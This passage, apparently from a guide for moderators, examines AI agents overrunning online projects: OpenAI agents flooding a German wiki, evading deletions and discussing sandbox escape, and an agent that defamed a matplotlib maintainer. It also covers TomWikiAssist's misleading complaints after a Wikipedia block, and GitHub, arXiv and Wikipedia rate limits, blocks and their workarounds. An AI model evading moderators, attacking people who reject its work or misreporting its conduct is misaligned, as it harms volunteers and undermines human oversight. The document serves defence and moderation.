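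On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, and the timing makes this likely but not certain. A final burst of edits, on a different topic, followed on 1 and 2 July.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who reviewed some of the messages, compared them to the work of an underground network, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The backup pages show that some agents adapted to the moderator's actions, but they are weaker evidence of the agents' motives. An agent that needs its notes has a reason to copy them somewhere safer, regardless of who is deleting them or why.

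The researchers had only the posts as evidence, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents did. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but its statement didn't address details such as the impersonation.

### The different totals and dates

News reports gave several totals for the agents' edits. Most of the differences come from what each one counts.

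| Total | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 | Agent edits on DseWiki, as a minimum | Seetharaman and Satter |
| About 17,000 | Suspected agent edits on DseWiki | SiliconANGLE, eSecurity Planet |
| About 18,000 | Agent posts on all the sites the researchers examined | SiliconANGLE, eSecurity Planet |

The first two figures are compatible, since 17,000 is more than 15,000. The third also includes about 1,000 posts on other sites. Some reports, including those by Ars Technica and dpa-AFX, attributed all 18,000 to DseWiki, probably by mistake.

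TechSpot gives a fourth figure, 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages, for the dataset the researchers published. That dataset contains 3,103 agent names, while the researchers counted more than 3,700 in total. It is probably a subset of the same material, since it has about 81% of the posts and 84% of the names.

The reported durations vary for similar reasons. The first and last edits on DseWiki were 40 days apart, which matches the six weeks reported in Ars Technica. Fortune (2026) reports "roughly two months", which fits better if the count starts with the test edits elsewhere on 11 May.

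Reports disagree more seriously about when anyone first noticed the activity. The moderator noticed it on 2 June, nine days after the first posts. In late August, outside researchers found it and traced it to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, and SecurityWeek also describes the activity as unnoticed for three months, though both mention efforts to delete the pages.

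The volunteer moderator noticed the problem while there was still time to prevent most of the damage, since about 13,000 of the 17,000 edits came in the week from 16 June. But deleting pages didn't stop the agents from making new ones, so better detection isn't the obvious remedy in this case.

### Cleaning up after agents

Moderators should therefore stop new pages from appearing before they start deleting old ones. Many wikis let administrators restrict page creation to trusted accounts or make the whole site read-only for a while. On a busy wiki, this turns away many legitimate contributors. On DseWiki, it would have turned away almost nobody, because a site that gets 20 edits in ten years averages only one every six months.

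It makes sense to lock page creation first and leave existing pages open for as long as possible, so that people can still correct articles. If the agents move to existing pages, the moderator can restore a good version of each, and can lock editing too if the agents make large numbers of edits. A lock protects the wiki but may not end the activity, because the agents were already using several websites and might move to another.

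Next, before deleting anything, the moderator should save the edit history, account names, edit times and server access logs as evidence. Many servers overwrite their logs after a few weeks. The DseWiki researchers arrived about two months after the main burst and could still identify the source only because the edit history and network records had survived. Access logs also contain ordinary visitors' IP addresses, so the copy should stay private.

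Deleting pages by title was a sensible way to keep one's place in a long list, but it ignored who had created each page and when, which was the best information about which pages were bad. It also gave the agents a pattern to exploit. Selecting pages by account or date would have removed the ZZZ pages with the rest.

Moderators can choose which edits to revert by account or by date, and which works better depends on the site. The agents made about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, or roughly five per name, so going through the accounts one at a time would have been slow. But almost nobody else was editing DseWiki, so the moderator could have treated every change since 24 May as suspect, deleting pages created since then and returning older pages to their last version before that date. Restoring a recent backup of the whole site would do the same in one step, as long as the moderator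 saved the evidence first.

On a busy wiki, moderators should select edits by account instead of rolling back the whole site. If people make 500 edits an hour and agents make 50, rolling back a full day would undo 1,200 agent edits and 12,000 human ones. Where the agents change names constantly, moderators should select by a combination of network address and time. Nearly all the suspected edits on DseWiki came from one cloud service, so even a busier site could have separated most of them from its regular contributors' work. Someone should still check a sample before deleting.

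Some damage may be outside the wiki's pages. Seetharaman and Satter report that the researchers found attempts to tamper with the DseWiki site. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called this attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description. A moderator in this position should check the site's settings and administrator accounts, and remove any account that imitates an administrator.

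The lock should stay in place for some weeks after the edits stop. The July burst came nine days after the agents had stopped editing, and a moderator can't tell from the wiki alone whether the operator has shut the agents down or is about to start another run.

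## Limiting rates and restricting who may contribute

A moderator who locks page creation on a wiki doesn't have to work out which accounts are agents, because the lock applies to everyone. Several other measures have the same advantage because they limit all contributors, or a whole class of them such as new accounts. These measures are a step between warning one contributor and blocking one account.

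| Measure | What it does | Who can carry on much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps the number of actions in a given time | Anyone who works slowly |
| Cap on open submissions | Caps how many of a user's submissions can await review at once | People with only a few in progress |
| Review before publication | Hides a change from readers until someone approves it | Trusted editors |
| Page protection | Stops some users from editing a page | Established accounts, or only administrators |
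| Trusted contributors only | Refuses submissions from everyone else | Members and people they have approved |
| Closing a channel | Ends one way of contributing | Nobody, through that channel |

A rate limit controls how fast work arrives. Wikipedia's convention for bots is 20 edits a minute, and wiki software can enforce a much lower limit on new accounts. If a new account can save only one edit a minute, an agent that would have made 600 edits in ten minutes makes ten, and a moderator can keep up with the reverts. A cap on open submissions controls how much work can pile up. If the cap is three, an agent may send three pull requests within a second, but it can't send a fourth until one is closed or merged.

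### GitHub's controls in 2026

*Limiting interactions in your repository* describes GitHub's older, temporary limits, which let maintainers stop certain users from commenting, opening issues or creating pull requests for between 24 hours and six months. The mildest setting affects only accounts less than a day old that have never contributed to the project, so a bot's operator can get past it by registering accounts a day early. The next affects everyone whose code the project has never accepted, and the strictest affects everyone without permission to change the project's code directly.

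In February 2026, GitHub added two pull request settings with no expiry date. Maintainers can turn pull requests off, which also hides the existing ones, or let only collaborators with write access create them. Turning them off suits a project that publishes a copy of code developed elsewhere. Under the second setting, outsiders can still read and comment on pull requests.

Both settings shut out every newcomer. On 17 June, GitHub introduced a milder restriction that lets each project cap how many pull requests an outsider may have open in it at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted outsiders by adding them to a bypass list, without giving them any control over the code.

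Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count toward that user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. A user therefore can't get around the limit by handing the work to Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. An agent whose operator has registered a separate account for it presumably gets a separate limit. Drafts don't count toward the limit, so an agent can also keep any number of them open and mark three as ready for review.

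GitHub listed several further controls in June and has since released some of them. From 29 June, maintainers could restrict issue creation to collaborators. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) treats this as part of a wider shift towards controlling what comes into projects that remain public. The drawback is that a user who finds a fault must persuade a collaborator to report it. GitHub loosened the rule slightly in August. People who help sort issues but can't change the code may now open them too, according to GitHub's *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions* (2026).

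GitHub added the option to archive pull requests on 16 July. Archiving closes and locks a request and hides it from everyone except the project's administrators, who can archive requests in bulk, according to GitHub's *Repository admins can archive pull requests* (2026). GitHub had earlier promised a way to delete pull requests, but some organisations must keep records for legal reasons. Archiving also preserves evidence that could later help to identify an operator.

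In June, GitHub was still developing a cap on open issues. It planned to automatically exempt contributors who had an older account, belonged to the organisation or already had a merged pull request. This would save maintainers from keeping a list by hand. But an operator can wait for an account to age, and an agent can get one good small fix merged before it submits anything worse.

The largest gap is that a limit in one project doesn't stop an account from opening a single pull request in each of several hundred projects, as GitHub acknowledged. In June it was only exploring a remedy, and it doesn't appear to have launched one since. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes the closest alternative, a setting from August that lets an organisation manage the limits for all its repositories in one place, but this doesn't restrict an agent that moves between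 unrelated organisations.

### Why merged pull requests are a poor measure

GitHub justified the cap by citing growth in merged pull requests, from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million a month by June 2026. Growth has since sped up. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*, that merges had nearly doubled in a year. The September figures covered in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) showed a fourfold increase.

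But a count of merged pull requests leaves out the careless ones that maintainers reject. Suppose a project merges 50 pull requests a month and rejects 50, and a year later merges 50 and rejects 500. Its reviewers now handle 550 a month instead of 100, but the number of merges hasn't changed.

The number of pull requests opened better reflects reviewers' workload. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that agents opened 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when they opened about 110 million, six times as many as in March. These figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and up to 275 million in September.

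Even this total is a poor measure of unwanted work. GitHub excluded spam and the bots it could identify, so the total omits some of what maintainers complain about. In September, 90% of the agent-started pull requests were merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others. Many of the agent-started ones probably came from developers using agents on their own projects. A volunteer who gets pull requests from strangers' agents may find a far smaller share worth merging.

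### What a cap per account cannot limit

Suppose a project's maintainers can review 20 pull requests a week and take the oldest first. They limit each account to three open requests. People outside the project always have 17 requests waiting, and an agent opens a new request as soon as a maintainer closes one of its existing ones.

| | One agent account | 100 agent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' requests waiting | 3 | 300 |
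| People's requests waiting | 17 | 17 |
| Wait for a new request | 1 week | About 16 weeks |
| Agents' share of the 20 weekly reviews | 3 | About 19 |

The cap stops one account from opening all 300 requests, but if an operator spreads them across 100 accounts, it does almost nothing except force the operator to register those accounts. How hard that is depends on the platform's sign-up checks, which a single project doesn't control. The agents on DseWiki used more than 3,700 names and posted about five times under each, so a limit of three posts per name would still have let through as many as 11,100 posts.

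GitHub's cap also limits only how many pull requests an account can have open at once. Each time a maintainer closes one, the account may open another, so rejecting an agent's work faster lets it send more. If a maintainer closes every request an hour after it arrives, an account allowed three open requests can send 72 a day. Blocking the account is the only way to stop this without shutting out other people.

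A cap on the number of pull requests doesn't limit their size either. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. A member of the project's technical steering committee had generated it with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. A cap would have counted this as one request, and might not have applied to somebody that senior, who would normally have write access.

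A project could instead cap the total number of requests from all outsiders, say at ten a week. This protects reviewers however many accounts an operator registers, but it doesn't protect newcomers. If the first ten requests get the places, agents that check for openings every second will take them all. If the maintainers draw ten at random from the 317 requests in the example, only about one place every two weeks will go to a person.

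### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, chose to limit the flow. Since 1 October 2026 each submitter may send two papers a month. Volunteers check submissions before the site publishes them, and they used to restrain the few people who sent far more than one person could plausibly write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that AI tools had made that practical limit uncertain. The cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

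Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

Under the rules described in The Insider (2026), rejected papers count toward the limit of two a month, because moderators have already spent time on them. This closes the gap in GitHub's design, since an author can't immediately replace a rejected paper with another. An older limit of three papers under review at once also remains. But a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a group of five can submit ten a month by taking turns.

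Submissions then rose by about 4% in a month to a record of about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The average monthly increase over the previous two years was just under 3%, so growth does not appear to be slowing.

This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because the cap affects only people who would have sent more than two papers. Suppose 35,000 people send one paper each in September and 1,000 people send five each, for a total of 40,000. In October the cap cuts the second group's output from 5,000 papers to 2,000. If 5,000 more people send one paper each that month, the total still rises to 42,000, even though everyone obeyed the cap.

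The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the cap achieved what arXiv wanted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors for taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that their low-quality papers had delayed the checking of good ones by days or even weeks. If those delays get shorter, the cap will have helped even if submissions keep rising.

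### Page protection and pending review on wikis

Wikis can restrict a single page and leave the rest open. On English Wikipedia, semi-protection stops edits by people without an account and, generally, by accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits. Full protection allows only administrators to edit. People who can't edit the page can normally still propose a change on its talk page, and administrators usually set a date when the protection ends.

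These thresholds are a weak test of whether an account deserves trust. At 20 edits a minute, an agent makes 500 edits in 25 minutes, so the main obstacle is the waiting time, which an operator can get around by registering accounts a month ahead. The thresholds do stop agents that keep changing names. On DseWiki, for example, the average account made about half as many edits as semi-protection requires.

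Page protection works well when the trouble is limited to a few known pages, such as a fight over one politician's biography. It is much less useful against an agent that adds one error to each of a thousand articles, because an administrator would have to protect pages the agent hasn't reached yet. Protecting every page would end open editing for newcomers.

Pending review is a compromise in which new editors can still change a page, but most readers see the last approved version until an experienced editor accepts the edit. German Wikipedia uses such a system on all its articles. English Wikipedia began a two-month trial in June 2010, removed the feature in 2011 after a discussion among editors, and agreed in 2012 to restore it for selected pages.

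Pending review makes a wiki work more like a code project, in that readers don't see the bad edits but somebody still has to check them. If an agent makes 600 edits in ten minutes and each takes half a minute to check, the reviewers have five hours of work. Good edits can also be delayed, because a correction that someone makes on top of an unapproved edit may have to wait until a reviewer has dealt with both. Pending review therefore works best with a rate limit that keeps new edits within the reviewers' capacity.

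### curl and the closing of channels

When reviewers can't keep up even with limits, they may close the channel. Curl's maintainers ended their paid programme for security reports on 1 February 2026, after a surge of low-quality reports. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg said that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

Each report took hours to check, according to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. If a check takes three hours and 15% of reports are genuine, the maintainers spend 20 hours per real flaw, which may be worthwhile for a program as widely used as curl. If only 5% are genuine, they spend 60 hours per real flaw.

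A cap on each account would have suited curl badly, because a stranger's first report can be important. Ending the payments instead removes a reason to submit guesses. When there is a reward, an operator can submit a hundred generated reports at almost no cost and profit if one is right. But some skilled researchers also work for the money and may turn to other projects.

Curl's maintainers ended the payments but did not ban AI. Some projects in Yang and colleagues' sample went further and suspended all pull requests from outsiders, and some moved their work to another website. Moving may help a project escape agents that search only the old site, though agents can follow, and the project also loses casual contributors who have accounts there.

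### Newcomers and reviewers' time

GitHub acknowledged in February that restrictions can do the most harm to first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it made its controls optional. Robles and German similarly warned that filters could drive away future maintainers. Both warnings are plausible, but neither includes a count of the newcomers a project lost after restricting access.

The evidence that restrictions save time is also mostly testimony. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, told GitHub that the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had been dealing with enthusiastic users who sent many pull requests needing almost identical reviews, and AI had made this worse. Even the maintainers of OpenClaw, the platform that crabby-rathbun ran on, had built their own bots to fight spam.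 GitHub chose these comments to promote its new feature, and none gives a figure for hours saved, but they show that maintainers of very different projects had the same problem.

Some restrictions hurt newcomers more than others. A cap of three hardly affects someone sending a first patch, and it can even help. In the earlier example, if one account had opened 300 requests, a newcomer would have waited about 16 weeks for a review without the cap, compared with one week with it. Leaving a project completely open therefore also hurts newcomers, because they wait behind everything the agents send.

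Restricting pull requests to collaborators does much more harm because it shuts out newcomers who might have become regular contributors. Suppose five newcomers a week send a patch and one in 25 later becomes a regular. The project loses about one future regular if the restriction lasts a month and about ten if it lasts a year. If agents take up 19 of the project's 20 weekly reviews, at an hour each, the restriction saves 19 hours a week. On these numbers, a month's restriction during a surge of agent pull requests is easy to justify, but a permanent one is harder to defend because the regulars lost each year might have taken over some of the reviewing.

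Some projects accept contributions from strangers but add a step first. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, invite people to contribute code after a discussion. An agent can take part in a discussion too, but reading a short proposal takes less time than reviewing a finished patch, and a maintainer can ask who is responsible before any code arrives. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, an experimental system, requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for each contributor. This is harder on capable newcomers who know nobody in the project. A maintainer could give them a small task and vouch for them once they have explained their work, though this takes up some of the time that the restriction was meant to save.

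## Blocking an agent and handling its complaints

Rate limits and access rules slow down everyone they cover, but a block stops one account or network address, so an administrator has to choose a target and may choose the wrong one. Blocked people often object, and agents can too. The agent TomWikiAssist objected to its block on Wikipedia in March 2026, a month after another agent, crabby-rathbun, attacked the matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request.

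### What a block stops

A Wikipedia block stops someone from editing but not from reading, which doesn't require an account. Administrators could have blocked every account that OpenAI's agents used on Wikimedia's sites without stopping the millions of automated requests that Help Net Security reported.

As of April 2024, Wikipedia's blocking policy gave administrators a choice of several blocks.

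| Type of block | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, on an account | Editing up to ten chosen pages, or whole areas of the site | Everything else |
| Soft, on an account | All other editing by that account | Its own talk page; other accounts, including new ones |
| Hard, on an account | The same, plus editing and registration from the addresses it uses | Its own talk page; a new account at a new address |
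| Soft, on an address | Editing without an account, and registration | Existing accounts that log in there |
| Hard, on an address | All editing and registration | Exempt accounts; every other address |

A hard block on an account works through an autoblock, which blocks the address the account last used and any other address from which it tries to edit. The autoblock also applies to other accounts that try to edit from those addresses, unless they are exempt. A blocked user who tries to edit from a library therefore spreads the block to the library's connection. But an operator who registers a new account at a new address never triggers the autoblock, because nothing connects the new account to the old one.

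Blocking an IP address can affect bystanders, because many people may share it and an internet provider may later reassign it to someone else. Under the policy, administrators should check who else uses an address, and should rarely, if ever, block one indefinitely. They may block open proxies, which relay traffic for anyone, as soon as they find them.

Temporary blocks don't work well for agents. They give a person time to think, but an agent on a daily schedule starts editing again when the block expires. An indefinite block makes more sense for a program because it can last until somebody has dealt with the cause.

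If a blocked user comes back under another name, administrators can block the new account and restart the original block. They don't always have to prove that the same person runs both accounts, because a new account that behaves like a blocked one in the same context, and seems to exist only for that purpose, is subject to the same penalties. This rule helps with agents because their operators are hard to identify. But agents built on the same model may behave alike by coincidence. If two strangers each set an agent to write about AI safety, an administrator might block the second agent for what the first one did.

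Blocks normally cover one wiki. Stewards, volunteers with powers across all Wikimedia wikis, can lock an account so that nobody can log in to it on any of them. Neither measure affects what an agent posts on its own blog.

### Broken bots and unapproved agents

When an approved bot malfunctions, Wikipedia's bot policy advises editors to first use the stop button that many operators put on the bot's user page, then talk to the operator. If there is no button or the matter is urgent, editors should request a block. If only one task is faulty and it can be switched off separately, administrators should disable it and let the others run.

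An administrator who blocks the bot should use a soft block, because an autoblock could also stop the operator or unrelated bots on the same server. An administrator should lift the block once the operator has repaired the bot. Nobody has to apologise or promise to behave better, because nobody broke a rule.

Unapproved bots also get a soft block, which the policy says to lift once the bot gains approval. Repairs don't end the block, since the program may already be working as its operator intended. An agent that writes articles has had almost no chance of approval since the guideline of 20 March 2026, so in practice its operator can only get the block lifted by proposing different work.

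A soft block is also weak against agents because it leaves registration open at the same address, on the assumption that the operator will want to discuss the problem. An agent trying to get around the block can register another account within a minute. The policy recommends the autoblock for disruptive or malicious accounts, so an administrator could reasonably start with a soft block and switch to a hard one if a second account appears.

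The policy treats a bot's edits as its operator's, so administrators can block the operator too. They may then block any bots linked to that person for the same period. For someone running a dozen agents, this is a far more serious penalty than losing one of them, but administrators can use it only when they know which account is the operator's.

### How a blocked user appeals

Administrators should post a clear, specific reason for a block on the blocked user's talk page, where the user can then request an unblock. Wikipedia's guide to appealing a block says that some people are caught by a block meant for somebody else, and that accounts blocked by mistake will be restored very quickly.

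An administrator with no part in the dispute reviews a request to lift a block. The administrator who imposed the block may comment but shouldn't turn the request down, and by convention the same reviewer doesn't usually consider a second request about the same block. Anyone may join the discussion. Administrators commonly lift a block because it was a mistake, the one who imposed it didn't know all the circumstances, the situation has changed, or the user has promised to change.

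Reviewers can attach conditions if the user agrees to them, such as staying away from a topic or using only one account. They can also lift a block temporarily so the user can join a discussion about it, provided the user edits nothing else.

There is no fixed limit on unblock requests, but administrators can stop a user who abuses the process from editing the talk page. The user can still appeal through a separate ticket system. Some blocks have a different appeal process. For example, only volunteers with access to private network data can reconsider a block based on that data, and users banned by the community must usually appeal to the community.

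A bot's operator can also use a public noticeboard to challenge the refusal of a bot request. The Bot Approvals Group decides only whether a task may run, so complaints about an operator's behaviour, and an operator's complaints about other editors, go through ordinary dispute resolution.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors to remove a blocked user's suspected AI text in bulk, but only after the user has had enough time to appeal and any appeal or discussion of the block has ended. The text must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely AI-generated. Editors who remove it should invite others to restore it on their own responsibility, provided that it meets the site's rules.

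### TomWikiAssist

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software firm Covexent, set up TomWikiAssist on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model. The account began editing in the first week of March 2026 and wrote new articles on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future, and on constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two approaches to training and supervising AI models. According to IBTimes UK, editors accepted some of its changes at first, and the agent claimed to check its citations against databases of academic papers.

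The Wikipedian considered the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that after volunteers flagged the agent's writing on 6 March, an editor contacted the account, which immediately admitted to being an AI agent. In the notice on its user page, the agent took responsibility for the accuracy of its work. It also admitted that it had not applied for bot approval.

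Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account indefinitely as an unapproved bot. Lebleu later said editors had been lucky, because other agents have good reason not to reveal themselves. Editors also posted a trigger text meant to stop the agent. According to The Wikipedian, the text worked the first time and failed the second, apparently after a change to the agent's code, but Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that it didn't work.

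Some days after the block, Lebleu returned to the agent's talk page, which the agent could still edit, and asked what the account was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered that the operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed them before they went live. It also gave a name for him, which raised the privacy problem described earlier. When another editor asked it to identify his GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, it declined.

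The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. It accused one editor of calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and described the trigger text as harassment. It also argued that asking who operated it was an attack on a private individual. Because it was blocked, it couldn't post the complaint on the noticeboard for such matters, so it asked any uninvolved editor to post it there. An administrator responded by stopping the account from editing the talk page.

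In its blog post of 12 March, TomWikiAssist called the block "fair" but objected that editors had asked about its identity and hardly mentioned its edits. The post left out the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before the block, but its account had started only days earlier. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* brought the case to wider attention later that month, quoting the agent's closing complaint that it could no longer reply.

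Some reports, including *Wikipedia bans AI-written content, bot hits back with angry blog posts* (Arora, 2026), wrongly place the block after the guideline against AI-written articles. The agent described the block in its post on 12 March, eight days before editors adopted the guideline, so the guideline can't have been the reason for the block. According to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), Lebleu, who had imposed the block, also proposed the guideline, with help from a group of editors who clean up AI text. The case may therefore have influenced the vote.

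Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked articles on some important subjects and that the agent could add them reasonably well. He accepted that editors might want to block it, but thought they had gone too far by trying to manipulate it and identify him. In an interview with the journalist Bill Adair, summarised in Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, he took full responsibility for any mistakes the agent made. He didn't regret the experiment, but partly regretted its effect on editors who had felt confused or threatened.

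### The agent at matplotlib

Crabby-rathbun, an agent that also called itself MJ Rathbun, had no Wikipedia account to block. The dispute began when it sent matplotlib a small change meant to make the library faster, in response to an issue that the maintainers had labelled as suitable for a first contribution. Scott Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than fixing it would have taken, because the aim was to give a new programmer some practice, as Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

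Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code. The agent replied in the same thread with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder", according to Willison's (2026) commentary *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which has the same title as Shambaugh's account. The roughly 1,100-word post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent had researched him before writing it, and he disputed some of its claims.

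The agent later published an apology, but it went on sending code to other projects and blogging about them. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its attack and readers hadn't seen the original discussion. That figure is one person's impression of scattered comments, but it suggests that a false complaint from an agent can do some harm even when the moderators reject it.

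The maintainers eventually considered the code on its merits. They decided the speed gain varied too much from machine to machine to be worth the trouble, so they wouldn't have merged the change no matter who had sent it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The statement appears in Shambaugh's follow-up post, also available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator said that nobody had told the agent to attack Shambaugh and that nobody had read the post before it went up. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology for any harm the experiment might have done to Shambaugh. The operator didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six days after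 the attack.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub not to delete its account, so that the public could still see what happened. The account then went quiet, probably because the operator turned the agent off. That would have stopped it in all of the many projects where it had been active, which no single project could have done. However, nobody has been publicly named and held responsible. The AI Incident Database's record of the case, *Incident 1373*, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

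### How far a person steered each agent

Jacobs initially asked TomWikiAssist to contribute to articles it found interesting. After several edits, he let it act alone and stopped checking its work closely. He found some of the resulting articles quite strange. His account and the agent's agree that it chose the articles itself. He may have prompted the blog posts that followed, so they are poor evidence that the agent decided on its own to protest.

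Crabby-rathbun's operator had told the agent to find faults in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It ran on scheduled jobs that checked for mentions, looked for projects and answered comments, and it kept a blog so the operator could follow its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator's only instruction was to act more professionally.

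The operator had also given the agent a personality file, or at least let it keep one. The file contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down when it was right. It is unclear who wrote these lines, because the agent could edit the file and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative instructions had appeared. An agent with these instructions was likely to respond badly to a refusal, even if nobody told it to attack anyone.

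Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The main evidence is a log of the account's activity. According to another of Shambaugh's posts in the AI Incident Database, it shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into this stretch. The agent also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them.

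This is strong evidence that a program was doing the work, but much weaker evidence of who had the idea. Scheduled jobs run all night whether or not the operator typed an instruction that evening. Willison thought an agent like this might well act this way by itself, but also pointed out that someone could easily have prompted it. The operator's statement is anonymous, nobody can check it, and it plays down the operator's own part. The 75% is a reasonable personal estimate from the person who looked at the evidence most closely, but the evidence can't support a precise figure.

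In both cases the operator set a goal, left the agent to pursue it, and occasionally stepped in after things went wrong. The agents did more than pass on their operators' words, but they remained under their operators' control. A moderator who gets a complaint from such an agent can't tell whether anyone behind it holds the view it expresses.

### Whether an agent may appeal

Wikipedia's blocking policy describes appeals by "users" and doesn't mention agents. In October 2026, Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged that agents raise problems "that no one has solutions for". But editors were already arguing about what a program may do on its own behalf before language models existed. Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View*, a collection of essays about Wikipedia, describes an editor named Tawker whose bot put forward a nomination statement. Other editors removed the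 statement, one of them as vandalism. Tawker restored it under his own account and defended the bot's right to stand.

The best reason to let an agent appeal a block is that appeals correct mistakes. An administrator may block the wrong account, misread an edit or overlook the operator's existing approval. The encyclopedia loses useful work if nobody points out the mistake, and the agent may be the first to notice it. Editors already rely on bots to detect vandalism, so a report can be useful even if no human wrote it.

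Editors would also have been wrong to dismiss two of TomWikiAssist's complaints just because an agent had made them. If it says an editor insulted it, anyone can check the talk page's history for the insult. Its objection to questions about its operator concerned a real person, whom the privacy rules protect no matter who objects.

But the strength of some claims depends on who makes them. The agent complained that the trigger text interfered with a contributor's ability to join a discussion. This is a serious charge if the contributor is a person, because people have a recognised interest in being heard, but a much weaker one if the contributor is an unapproved program that the rules didn't allow to edit. Editors would have to decide whether an agent is entitled to take part before they could judge this part of the complaint, so the complaint can't be used to prove that entitlement.

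Crabby-rathbun demanded that maintainers judge the code. One reader commented on Shambaugh's blog that they could have avoided the whole dispute by rejecting the change for its technical faults. That might have given the agent less to write about, but the maintainers would have had to spend time reviewing the code, and the agent, unlike a newcomer, would have learned nothing from the discussion.

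The main practical objection to hearing agents' complaints is the time they take. In a few seconds, an agent can write a long, polite appeal that cites six policies, and a volunteer may need half an hour to check it. Crabby-rathbun's attack contained obvious factual errors, but Shambaugh noted that few readers have time to check every claim they see. In The Wikipedian's judgement, TomWikiAssist caused far more trouble on its talk page than in the encyclopedia.

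The number of blocks makes this worse. The headline of an article by Ryan McGrady, which Techdirt republished in July 2026, put the number of Wikipedia bans at 20 million, or about 2,200 a day over the site's 25 years. If one blocked user in 100 appealed and each appeal took ten minutes to review, reviewers would need a little under four hours a day. If agents appealed automatically and half of all blocks led to an appeal, reviewers would need about 183 hours a day. The appeal rates and review time are invented, but they show how much the system depends on most blocked users not appealing. A limit of one appeal per block wouldn't help in this example, because each account sends only one.

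An agent may also be unable to keep the promises that reviewers often want before they lift a block. It can write "I will not create any more articles", and if it keeps good notes it may stick to this more reliably than a person would. But the promise holds only as long as the agent's operator goes along with it, and the operator can delete the notes, rewrite the agent's instructions or move it to another model. Crabby-rathbun's operator regularly switched between models from several companies.

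Crabby-rathbun made a related argument in a GitHub comment, claiming that it was unfair to blame the operator. A boss can retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, it said, but an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong on the most important point, because an operator can switch an agent off, as crabby-rathbun's apparently did a few days later. The agent also said that it could act only within the parameters it had been given, which is a good reason to get a promise from the person who sets them.

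These arguments can be reconciled. The possibility of error is a reason to read what an agent posts, at least when someone has time, and to correct the mistake if the agent is right. It doesn't entitle the agent to a hearing, a reply or a second review. Similarly, a court can act on a recording that proves someone innocent without giving the recording device a right to appeal.

### Leaving appeals to the operator

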